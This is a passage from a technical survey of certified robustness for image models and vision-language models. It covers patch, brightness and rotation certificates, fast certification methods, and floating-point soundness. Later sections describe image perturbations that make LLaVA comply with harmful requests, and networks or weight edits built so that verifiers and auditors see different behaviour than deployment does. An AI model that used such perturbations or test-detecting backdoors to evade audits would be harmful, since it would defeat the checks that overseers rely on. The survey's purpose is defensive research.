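*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest later improvement, with certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser's. That would bring the ImageNet figure for a 2% patch to 75.5%. The system needs only one round of masking, and places the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

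This voting rule seems to fail against some patches. Suppose there are 36 masks, $k = 4$, and a patch turns "dog" into "cat". The four masks that hide the patch give "dog", and the rule works if the other 32 all give "cat". But if one of those 32 also gives "dog", perhaps because it hides most of the patch, "dog" appears five times. No label then appears exactly four times, so the system returns the majority label, "cat". A valid certificate would have to rule out every such patch, and correct labels on masked copies of the clean image don't do that, so the 75.5% is best treated as unproven.

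Training classifiers better for PatchCleanser's own two rounds is safer, because the proof stays the same. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did this for ordinary photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. When the classifiers had only normal training, PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of the images.

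The masks caused the problem. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. On the smaller of two networks, a single central mask raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% on the larger network, while accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Under actual patch attacks, the defended network labelled 85.7% of signs correctly. That figure probably overstates its robustness, because the attack targeted the classifier without the masks and every patch was digital rather than printed.

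A gap of this size may be typical of traffic signs. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared certificates with real attacks for defences that raise an alarm instead of correcting the label. The certified share was close to the measured success rate on ImageNet, but much further below that rate on traffic signs.

In a car that remembers signs, a single correct reading is enough to defeat a hiding attack, so a defence that certifies 60% of single pictures might protect more than 60% of approaches to a sign. The gain depends on whether successive pictures of the same sign fail together, which seems likely when the cause of failure is a mask over its digits. However, memory makes fake signs more dangerous, because against them the defence has to be right in every picture.

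*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the same masking idea to pictures with several labels, such as a street scene with both a car and a bicycle.

### Brightness and blur

Changing an image's brightness moves it far in pixel space, but a single number describes the change. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing to that number instead of to the pixels. It brightens or darkens many copies of an image, each by a random amount, and returns the most common label.

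Suppose the random shift comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$, and an attacker has already shifted every pixel value by $b$. The two shifts simply add up, so all the attacker has done is to move the centre of the bell curve by $b$. The smoothing theorem then applies in one dimension, and with a vote share of at least $p_A$ the label is safe if

$$|b| < \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\tau = 0.3$ and 91% agreement, the certificate covers every brightness shift of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an ℓ2 change of about 155. The radius can be this large because the guarantee covers only one line through pixel space, so a brightness change combined with a slight change to a few pixels may fall outside it.

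The proof only works if two changes in a row equal one change of the same kind. That fails when bright light saturates a camera's sensor, because darkening the picture afterwards doesn't bring back the lost detail. *TSS* models a brightness shift without capping pixel values, so its certificate applies to an idealised camera whose sensor never saturates.

Gaussian blur does combine in this way, since two blurs equal one stronger blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. An attacker can add blur but not remove it, and the system can exploit this by drawing its random blur from an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. At a standard deviation of 1, the certified shift in squared radius is $\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}$. With 99% agreement ($p_A = 0.99$), this is 3.9, compared with 2.3 for a bell curve.

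### Why rotation is harder

Rotating a digital picture twice by 15 degrees does not give quite the same result as rotating it once by 30 degrees. After a rotation, the new pixels fall between the old ones, and the software fills them in by averaging neighbours. Rotating twice repeats the averaging, and the resulting mismatch means the one-dimensional proof no longer works.

Li, Weber and colleagues return to ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to get around this. To certify every rotation between −30 and 30 degrees, the system goes through these steps:

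1. Rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles.
2. Compute an ordinary ℓ2 certificate for each rotated picture, check that they all have the same label, and note the smallest radius, $R$.
3. Compute an upper bound $M$ on the ℓ2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest picture in the series.
4. Certify the whole range if $M$ is smaller than $R$.

Step 3 must cover infinitely many angles, so the system measures the distance at a second, finer set of angles and adds a limit on how fast it can change between them. The finer set takes little compute because it requires no runs of the network. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 556 angles in the first set and 200 finer ones between neighbours. They also blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, about a fifth of the picture's area, because the corners move in and out of view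 as the image turns.

Rotation certificates thus depend on the small ℓ2 radii that smoothing provides, which makes the results weaker. The table gives figures for 500 ImageNet images, and its last two columns show accuracy when an attacker searches for the worst transformation in the range.

| Transformation | Certified | Certified model, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
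| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Change of size, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certificate is almost exact, and the certified model is far more robust than an ordinary one. For rotation, the two models do about equally well under attack. For changes of size, the ordinary model does much better, so an operator who chose the certified model would give up 13 points of tested accuracy for a guarantee that covers only about a quarter of images.

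Real scenes rarely change in only one way. The method certifies 26.6% of images against a combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a brightness change of up to 20%, and an ℓ2 change of 0.05. These rotations are all in the plane of the picture, so they don't cover the change in a sign's shape when it is seen from the side.

Fog, snow and frost have no such simple formula. Li, Weber and colleagues tested their models on simulated weather and other corruptions, but without certificates. The models did better than those trained with AugMix, a leading training method for such conditions, on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet.

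### Boxes around objects

An object detector returns box coordinates. A majority vote doesn't work for coordinates because noisy copies of an image rarely give exactly the same number, and a few wildly wrong boxes can move an average a long way. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues proposed median smoothing, which returns the middle value over the noisy copies.

The smoothing theorem limits how far an attack can change the share of noisy copies that put the left edge of a box below a given position. After any change of length up to $\epsilon$, the median therefore lies between two percentiles that the system can measure on the received image:

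$$\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\epsilon/\sigma).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile for the left edge is pixel 100 and the 84th is pixel 112, no attack within the budget can move the median outside that range, apart from sampling error.

The certificate thus gives a range within which each side of the box can move, and the evaluator can use the four ranges to calculate the worst possible overlap with the real object. It also requires a rule for matching boxes across noisy copies, including copies in which the detector misses the object. If the rule assigns infinitely large coordinates to a missing box, an object that the detector misses in more than 16% of the copies in this example has no upper limit on its position, and so no useful certificate.

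### Labels for every pixel

Segmentation, which labels every pixel, is closer to ordinary classification. The system can take a separate vote for each pixel, but each vote carries a risk of a false certificate. If that risk is limited to the usual 0.1% per vote, a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, could have up to about 50 falsely certified pixels on average.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev dealt with this in 2021 by correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of pixels, which here allows about 2 in 100 million per pixel. The chance of any false certificate in the image is then at most 0.1%.

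With 10,000 noisy copies, this strict limit lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to about 2.92σ. With 100 copies, the radius falls from 1.50σ to about 0.98σ. Pixels without a clear enough majority get no certificate. These are probably most common along the edges of objects, where a little noise can change the label, so a thin object such as a pole might have few certified pixels.

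The certificate guarantees that no change to the image within the radius alters the label of any certified pixel. The radius applies to the whole image, not to each pixel separately, so the guarantee is no stronger than for classification.

### Answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a vote over exact sentences would almost never produce a majority. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort the answers into categories before the vote. A second language model labels each answer as harmful or harmless, for example, or checks whether two answers mean the same thing. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, each command is a category.

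Earlier researchers had found that small changes to an image can make LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, comply with a harmful request sent with it. Seferis and colleagues gave the model harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank, each with an image. They kept the request fixed, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and had another model, Gemma 2, judge each answer.

The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. The radius was about half as large with 100 noisy copies as with 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. One of the requests examined in detail received no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy images.

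A certificate here means that most, but not necessarily all, answers to noisy copies would still count as harmless after any change to the image within the radius. If the majority is 60%, the model still gives a harmful answer to 40% of the noisy copies, so a system has to choose its reply from the majority category or refuse. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the words of the request.

The judge can be wrong too. Seferis and colleagues prove that the computed radius stays valid without correction as long as the judge errs less than half the time. Their proof assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, which is doubtful for a safety filter. Suppose that 55% of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses a fifth of them but never flags a harmless one. The judge is wrong on only 11% of the answers, but it counts 56% as harmless, so the system could certify "harmless"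 even though most answers are harmful.

A user who wants forbidden instructions can upload any picture and has no reason to stay close to an original. An ℓ2 limit makes more sense when the attacker alters a picture that somebody else will show to the model and doesn't want that person to notice.

### The effect of denoising on other tasks

The best smoothed ImageNet classifiers remove noise with a diffusion model, and this can damage information that other tasks need. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured the effect on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, with small added parts for four tasks. They added light or heavy noise to each image and removed it in a single step. These are the results for the smallest version of the network on images that nobody had attacked:

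| Task and measure | Unaltered | Light noise, removed | Heavy noise, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation, average overlap with the true regions | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Image retrieval, average precision | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |
| Depth, typical error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Heavy noise reduced performance on every task, and more on segmentation and retrieval than on classification. On the largest version, the depth error rose by 57%, from 0.42 to 0.66. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, and the segmentation map was empty.

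Light noise did almost no harm but gave little protection. At an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, the most effective attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%. Heavy noise withstood every attack the researchers tried.

They computed no certificates and ran each task on one denoised copy per image. A vote or a median over many copies might recover some of the loss, but it can't restore a boat that the denoiser removes from most copies. A classifier's accuracy after denoising is therefore a poor guide to how the same preprocessing would affect a robot that also needs to estimate depth.

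### Are norm limits worth certifying?

According to Mangal and colleagues, critics object that norm limits are both too weak and too strong, because real attackers don't keep to the limit and often lack the full control over the input that it assumes. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to norm-limited changes is a minimum requirement for using a model where security is critical.

This reply is convincing for uploaded files, because anyone who can upload a picture to a moderation filter can make tiny changes as easily as large ones. A filter that fails against tiny changes is therefore insecure, even if it withstands other attacks.

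The argument that norm robustness must come first is less convincing for cameras. PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a sticker covering 2% of the image, using an ordinary network not trained against norm-limited attacks. Such attacks would presumably fool that network on nearly every image, so a guarantee against stickers doesn't require norm robustness. An operator whose realistic attackers have only stickers would gain more from a patch certificate than from a norm certificate.

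Mangal and colleagues also call norm robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. The rotation certificate supports this claim because it combines many ordinary ℓ2 certificates. The brightness certificate supports it in part, because it reuses the smoothing theorem but applies it to one number instead of the pixels. The patch proof uses neither ℓ2 certificates nor the smoothing theorem.

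They also argue, more convincingly, that nobody can prove the guarantee people really want. A model would have to give the same label to any two pictures that look alike to a person, and nobody can define "look alike" precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Researchers certify norms because norms are exact, but that doesn't make a norm a good description of any particular attacker.

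Patches and brightness changes can also be defined exactly, and both can occur in front of a camera. Where an operator can describe the likely attack that precisely, a certificate for it seems more valuable than a larger ℓ2 radius. The striped patterns that confuse stereo cameras may not need a certificate. Rampazzi's team changed the matching software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance, which removes a cause of the error whether the stripes come from an attacker or a fence.

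## Can certificates be computed fast enough for live use?

Full smoothing certificates are far too slow for live video, but fast enough for a system that handles one image every few seconds. Adaptive sampling saves some computation and keeps the guarantee for each image. ProxC, a method from 2026, cuts computation about 40-fold but only limits the average failure rate. Two other recent methods have larger reported savings, but their certificates are doubtful or don't cover attacked images.

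### The cost of sampling

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 forward passes on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or about 900 passes a second. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images this way would take such a card more than 1,500 hours.

Better hardware has sped up certification less than one might expect, probably because researchers now smooth larger networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that standard sampling takes 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image, and its experiments used A100 data-centre cards.

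Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, and the system certifies every frame with only 2,000 noisy copies. This takes 60,000 passes a second, the full capacity of about 66 of the 2019 cards. With 100,000 copies per frame, it takes about 3,300 cards. The copies don't depend on one another, so running enough cards in parallel could keep the delay short, but it would add hardware and electricity costs.

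An operator can avoid live certification by measuring certified accuracy before deployment and then running only PREDICT, which returns a label without a radius. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, PREDICT with 100 copies at σ = 0.25 took 0.15 seconds per image and was right on 65% of images. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The operator then knows what share of test images had certificates, but not whether a given live image would get one.

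### Stopping the count early

A system that acts only on radii above a chosen budget only has to check whether each image's radius exceeds that budget, not compute the exact radius. This check is quick for easy images.

With σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, a label needs just over 84% of the vote to be certified. If an evaluator decides in advance to draw 40 noisy copies and all 40 agree, the lower bound on the label's vote share exceeds that threshold at the usual 0.1% failure rate. But an image whose true vote share is 85% needs about 16,000 copies for a 50% chance of a certificate.

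Voráček's confidence sequences make it safe to stop sampling early, though they need somewhat more copies than a fixed sample would. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports that his method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Park and colleagues tested two other adaptive rules on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10,000 copies per image. The rules used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average at strict settings, and 2,373 and 2,758 at looser settings. Certified accuracy at radius zero changed by at most 0.1 points.

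The second of these rules, at least as Park and colleagues implemented it, can check the votes up to ten times but wrongly computes the lower bound as if the sample size had been fixed from the start. So the true failure rate could in principle be up to ten times the stated one.

The slowest case also matters more for live use than the average. Images with close votes still use the full allowance of copies, and an attacker could make such images to slow the system down. A live system therefore needs a hard limit on copies, after which it refers the image to a person or some other fallback.

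Park and colleagues also describe incremental methods, which save work when an engineer modifies a model that already has certificates, for example by compressing it. If the old network assigned a label to at least 95% of an image's noisy copies, and the new network disagrees with it on at most 1% of them, the new network must assign that label to at least 94%.

Showing that disagreement is rare takes few copies. If the two networks agree on all of 700 copies, the disagreement rate is below 1% with 99.9% confidence. The failure probabilities of the two bounds add up. This reduces the compute needed to recertify a test set after each update, but it doesn't speed up certification of a new camera frame, which has no old samples to reuse.

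### RRISE: predicting the vote

RRISE moves the sampling to the training stage. Park and colleagues make 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record how the base classifier's votes split. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict that split from the clean image. The surrogate runs once per image in live use.

The surrogate may be overconfident, so a calibration step corrects it. On a set of held-out images, Park and colleagues measure how far the surrogate's top probability $q$ exceeds a lower bound obtained by sampling. They choose an offset $\delta$ at least as large as most of these excesses, and compute the radius as

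$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q - \delta).$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.16$, for example, the radius is about 0.81σ.

The preparation takes about as much computation as certifying the whole training set. Compared with full sampling, it therefore starts to save computation overall after roughly as many queries as there are training images, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 100,000 frames in under an hour. Compared with adaptive sampling, the savings on Tiny ImageNet start after 317,000 to 425,000 queries.

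Park and colleagues report that certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of its value under full sampling. They measured this at radius zero, on images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and with a permitted failure rate of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%.

The certified accuracies are also flawed. On CIFAR-100, RRISE scores 33.91% at every failure rate tested. But at a failure rate of 5%, the offset $\delta$ is 0.57, so $q - \delta$ can't exceed 0.43. A certificate requires more than 0.5, so the correct score is zero. The reported scores apparently leave out the offset, so we can learn little about certificates from the 0.84-point gap.

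At a 1% failure rate, the offsets rule out every certificate on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they limit the radius to about 0.06.

Attacks are a bigger problem for live use, because the calibration is valid only if future images come from the same source as the calibration images, and an attacked image doesn't. The surrogate is an ordinary network with no noise added to its input, so an attacker can presumably find a small change that makes it confident in a wrong label. The radius computed from that confidence would then give no guarantee of robustness.

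A valid radius for the original image wouldn't help either, because it applies to the smoothed classifier, while the system returns the surrogate's label. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring and recalibration when the incoming images change, but this wouldn't stop an attack on a single image. RRISE seems better suited to estimating how robust a model is on clean images than to defending a live system.

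### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: calculating the vote

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing calculates the effect of the noise instead of learning it. It treats the network as linear near the image, so Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes Gaussian noise on the label scores. It converts the noise on the scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of label probabilities. It then draws 100,000 such lists and counts how often the leading label has the highest probability. Each draw takes little compute because it doesn't run the network.

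The reported 494-fold speed-up was measured on SqueezeNet, a small network, running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The time to certify one CIFAR-10 image fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4. In the main experiments, certifying an ImageNet photograph still took 10.8 seconds, although this was about 2.3 times faster than with Voráček's method. Both times are too long to certify every frame of live video.

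The calculation also does not support a certificate. The confidence bound accounts for random variation in the 100,000 draws, but the algorithm does not account for the error in the approximation. The paper proves a limit on the error from switching to a Dirichlet distribution, but this limit applies when the scores vary little and contains a constant whose size is not stated. The linear step assumes small noise, but smoothing uses large noise.

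The paper's results suggest that the error is very large. On ImageNet, with a network trained without noise, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 67.0% certified accuracy at radius zero. Ordinary sampling, also without noise in training, gives 0.4%. Sampling 100,000 noisy copies of an image measures the vote almost exactly, and would normally certify a label that wins as little as 51% of it. If both figures describe the same network, the right label loses the vote on nearly all the images that the faster method certifies, and those certificates are false.

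### ProxC: a guarantee on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the guarantee for each image, called pointwise, with a limit on the failure rate over many images, called marginal. Its method, ProxC, uses a test that needs little compute in place of the certificate and limits how often that test is wrong.

Calibration happens once, before deployment, for a chosen radius $r$ and a permitted failure rate, here 5%:

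1. Collect 200 to 500 images from the same source as the future ones, but not from the training set. They need no labels.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each and note which images fail.
3. Add noise to each image once, and record the score that the base classifier gives to the image's label.
4. Set a threshold as low as possible while letting very few of the failed images score above it.

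In use, the system labels an image by a majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs one more copy and accepts the label if the score is above the threshold. This takes 51 passes instead of 2,000.

The threshold has to allow for attacks, although the calibration images are clean. If the original image has a full certificate, an attack within the radius can't change its label, so only the failed images matter. For those, the smoothing theorem limits how much an attack can help. If the test accepts noisy copies of the original with probability $p$, then after an attack of length $r$ it accepts with probability at most

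$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big).$$

With $r = 0.14$ and σ = 0.5, a probability of 2.7% can rise to at most 5%, so the calibration target is 2.7% on clean images. With 500 calibration images, no more than 12 failed images may score above the threshold. The same formula applies to the average over many images because it is concave in $p$.

Larger radii need stricter targets, so the test accepts fewer images. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

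| Radius | Certified by full smoothing | Accepted by ProxC | Passes per image if rejected images get a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | – |

At a radius of 0.75, the target rate on clean images is below 0.1%, and confirming a rate that low takes about 1,200 calibration images. With a vision transformer, a version that samples heavily during calibration raised the accepted share at a radius of 0.5 from about 38% to 50%, without adding work per image in live use.

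The last column shows a fallback mode, which runs the full certificate on every image that the fast test rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this mode accepts 72.4% of images, 2.3 points more than full smoothing. The extra images passed the fast test but have no full certificate. The fallback therefore recovers the certifiable images that the fast test rejects, but still gives only a marginal guarantee.

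### What a marginal guarantee permits

At the 5% setting, an attacker who alters every image within the radius may get the system to accept a changed label on up to one image in 20. Since the system accepts only 56% of images, these changed labels could make up about 9% of the labels it acts on. On the ImageNet test images, about 4% of accepted labels had no full certificate. On CIFAR-10 images under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, the measured failure rate stayed below 5% at every radius.

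Failures are more common in some classes and at scores near the threshold. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 12% of accepted cat and deer images had no full certificate, compared with 4% of accepted ship images. The failure rate was 10% to 11% among images that scored just above the threshold and 0.1% among the top tenth of scores. Separate thresholds for each class would even out the rates across classes, but each class would then need its own calibration images.

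The average is also valid only if the attacker doesn't choose which images arrive. This holds when the attacker can only alter other people's pictures. An attacker who uploads their own can search for an original that fails the full certificate but passes the quick test, and can resubmit it whenever the random noise leads to a rejection. A limit on the average doesn't limit how often that attacker succeeds.

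The labelling step has a smaller gap. The system takes a bare majority of 50 copies and, unlike PREDICT, doesn't abstain when the vote is close. An attack within the certified radius that brings the vote close to even may therefore produce the wrong label.

### Which systems can afford which method?

A Lipschitz network gives a deterministic certificate for each input in one pass, so it is the natural alternative for live use. The table compares the methods on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The third column includes only correctly classified images.

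| | Passes per image | Certified or accepted, and right | Passes per second at 30 frames | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 56.1% | 60,000 | Pointwise, with a small failure probability |
| ProxC | 51 | 48.5% | 1,530 | Marginal, up to 5% failures |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.2% | 30 | Pointwise, deterministic |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 1 | 35.0% | 30 | Pointwise, deterministic |

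A pass takes more computation in some models than in others. A ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters, so 51 passes through it involve about 1.3 billion parameter uses. One pass through the largest LipNeXt involves 2 billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to running time, but they suggest that LipNeXt's speed advantage over ProxC is much smaller than 51 to 1, and may not exist. LiResNet clearly needs the least computation of the four.

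For a system that must certify every frame, a Lipschitz network is the better choice if each decision needs its own guarantee, while ProxC is better if an average guarantee is enough and attackers can't choose the images. On the Raspberry Pi, SqueezeNet would take about 14 seconds to process even 2,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, so a small Lipschitz network is the only practical source of pointwise certificates there.

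Many video systems don't need a certificate for every frame. A car that certifies one cropped picture of a traffic sign per second needs 2,000 passes a second for full smoothing, which about two of the 2019 cards could handle.

Uploaded pictures can usually wait a few seconds. A platform that receives a million a day would need 2 billion passes for full smoothing with 2,000 copies per image, or about 26 of those cards running all day. Adaptive sampling would reduce that. A marginal guarantee is a poor fit because the uploaders choose the originals. A door camera or a hospital scanner handles so few images that a single card can run full smoothing on them, at about two seconds per image.

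Marginal guarantees fit best where nobody acts on a single answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* suggests two such uses, auditing large datasets and monitoring a model's robustness over time. In both, a known average error rate is enough to interpret the result.

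## Does the guarantee hold in the software and hardware that run the model?

The proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers round after almost every step. Rounding errors probably make few certificates false for ordinary networks, but a dishonest supplier can use them to build a network whose certificates are false. A more common risk is that the running system differs from the certified one, for example because an engineer has changed how it resizes images.

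### A sum that depends on its order

Most software represents a network's numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits. The format can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, which the computer rounds back down. The order of a three-number sum therefore matters:

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0, \qquad (16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1.$$

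The exact answer is 1.

Every value in a network's layer is a sum of many products. To save time, a graphics card splits the sum into blocks, works on them in parallel and combines the partial results. The block sizes depend on the chip and the software library. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard for such libraries specifies the inputs and outputs but not the order of the steps. In some operations, processors add their partial results as they finish, so the order can change between two identical runs.

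*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sum whose exact value is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994, and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905.

Differences this small can change a label only when two scores are almost tied, but an attacker can search for images that produce near-ties. Möller, Pirch and colleagues crafted 8-bit images that ordinary image classifiers label differently depending on the library. Their search pulls the image towards a different label for each library, which leaves it almost exactly on a decision boundary.

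A certificate with a wide margin rules out such ties. Suppose that rounding can shift any score by at most $e$. It can then affect two scores when the system computes the certificate and two more when it labels the attacked image, so the certified radius of a Lipschitz network becomes

$$R = \frac{M - 4e}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a margin of $M = 0.4$, $L = 1$ and $e = 0.00001$, the radius of about 0.283 shrinks by only 0.00003. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, expect the errors in such networks to be very small, because a low Lipschitz constant keeps one layer's errors from growing in the next. They add that software could track the errors during the forward pass and so make the certificate sound.

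### False certificates from smoothing

Smoothing has a less obvious weakness, which comes from floating-point rounding. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that takes a single number $x$, subtracts a fixed number $a$, adds $a$ back, and outputs 1 if the result equals $x$ and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the output is always 1, but in floating-point arithmetic rounding can make it 0. This rarely happens when $x$ was produced by adding noise to $a$, but it often happens when the noise was added to a different number.

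With $a = 210/255$ and σ = 0.5, almost all noisy copies of $a$ got the label 1, but only 46% of the noisy copies of zero did. A cautious version of the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around $a$, and the standard Clopper–Pearson bound would have given 1.9. Zero is 0.82 from $a$, inside both radii, but has the other label.

The theorem relies on overlap between the possible noisy copies of two nearby images. Rounding leaves traces of the original image in each noisy copy, and a classifier can use them to tell which image the copy came from. For typical CIFAR-10 images, Voráček and Hein could choose a second image, differing by at most two levels in each pixel value, so that a noisy copy of one had at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the other.

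Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. It had 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A supplier who knew the test images could combine this classifier with an ordinary network, which would handle all other images. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected laboratory tests.

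Their remedy is to use only whole-number pixel levels in the noisy images:

1. Compute the probability of each whole-number change in advance, using exact arithmetic.
2. Draw random 64-bit integers and convert them into changes with those probabilities.
3. Add the changes to the image, limit the results to a fixed range, and run the network on them.

This is equivalent to adding exact Gaussian noise and then rounding. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies. The procedure assumes only a source of fair random bits. In the single-number example, it certifies a radius of 0.6, so the certified region no longer reaches zero.

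The remedy changed almost nothing on ordinary classifiers. Voráček and Hein tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, and found that certified accuracy differed from the standard method's by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius. The test showed no sign that rounding had inflated earlier results, although they warn that a lack of counterexamples isn't a proof.

The extra time was negligible too, at 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82, but only because every image used the same noise. With fresh noise for each image, the time rose to 31.7 seconds, and on ImageNet it rose from 8.7 to 129 seconds. Reusing noise is safe if the evaluator fixed the test set before drawing the noise. In live use, an attacker who learned the stored noise could design an image around it, and the 0.1% failure limit would no longer apply. A live system therefore needs fresh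 noise and a faster way to generate it.

Rounding inside the network doesn't invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the theorem holds for any base classifier whose outputs don't depend on earlier inputs. The same classifier must run during certification and use.

### Verifiers and deployed networks

Methods that prove robustness from the weights can also allow for their own rounding, usually by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact output must lie between them. But a deployed network rounds too, so its output can differ from the exact one and may fall outside those bounds.

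In the three-number sum, a verifier that adds the numbers in the second order gets exactly 1, with no rounding to allow for. A chip that adds them in the first order gets 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds. If the rest of the network treats this value as a switch, the verifier has proved something about a network that behaves differently from the one in use.

Researchers have built networks on this principle that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested, including several well-known methods. The researchers also argue that bounding what a deployed network can output takes far more computation than bounding the exact output.

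Those failures needed specially built networks, but in 2021 Jia and Rinard found inputs on which a complete verifier made false claims about an ordinary pretrained network. Requiring the margin to exceed a small positive threshold, rather than zero, should prevent most such errors. It wouldn't stop a deliberate switch, because the network's designer can amplify the difference between 0 and 1 as much as they like.

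A supplier can also tamper with an existing model. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues altered the weights of standard vision networks so that chosen images got different labels on different graphics cards, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. An inspection on one type of card could therefore miss a fault that appears on another.

### Certificates that keep the model secret

Suppliers may not want to show their weights to an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove, without revealing the weights, that a verification method run on them certified a particular image.

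Such proofs work with whole numbers, so the software multiplies each value by a scaling factor and rounds it. Suppose it keeps three decimal places and computes a lower bound of 0.002 on the margin after five roundings. If each rounding could have raised the bound by up to 0.001, the correct bound may be as low as −0.003, and a negative bound doesn't justify a certificate.

Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) report in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols overlooked this gap. Their system uses interval calculations that stay sound despite the rounding, so it would issue no certificate in the example. It handles convolutional networks as well as simpler ones. It can also certify that a model treats similar individuals alike, up to 100 times faster than the best earlier zero-knowledge method.

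*Certified but Private*, by the developers of PANDA (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), reports that this rival system is faster than Azkaban and produces smaller proofs. For a digit classifier with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took just under four minutes to prove one certificate on a single processor core, and about ten seconds to check it. The prototype leaves out the steps that hide the weights, which the paper estimates would add only a small constant factor to the proving time.

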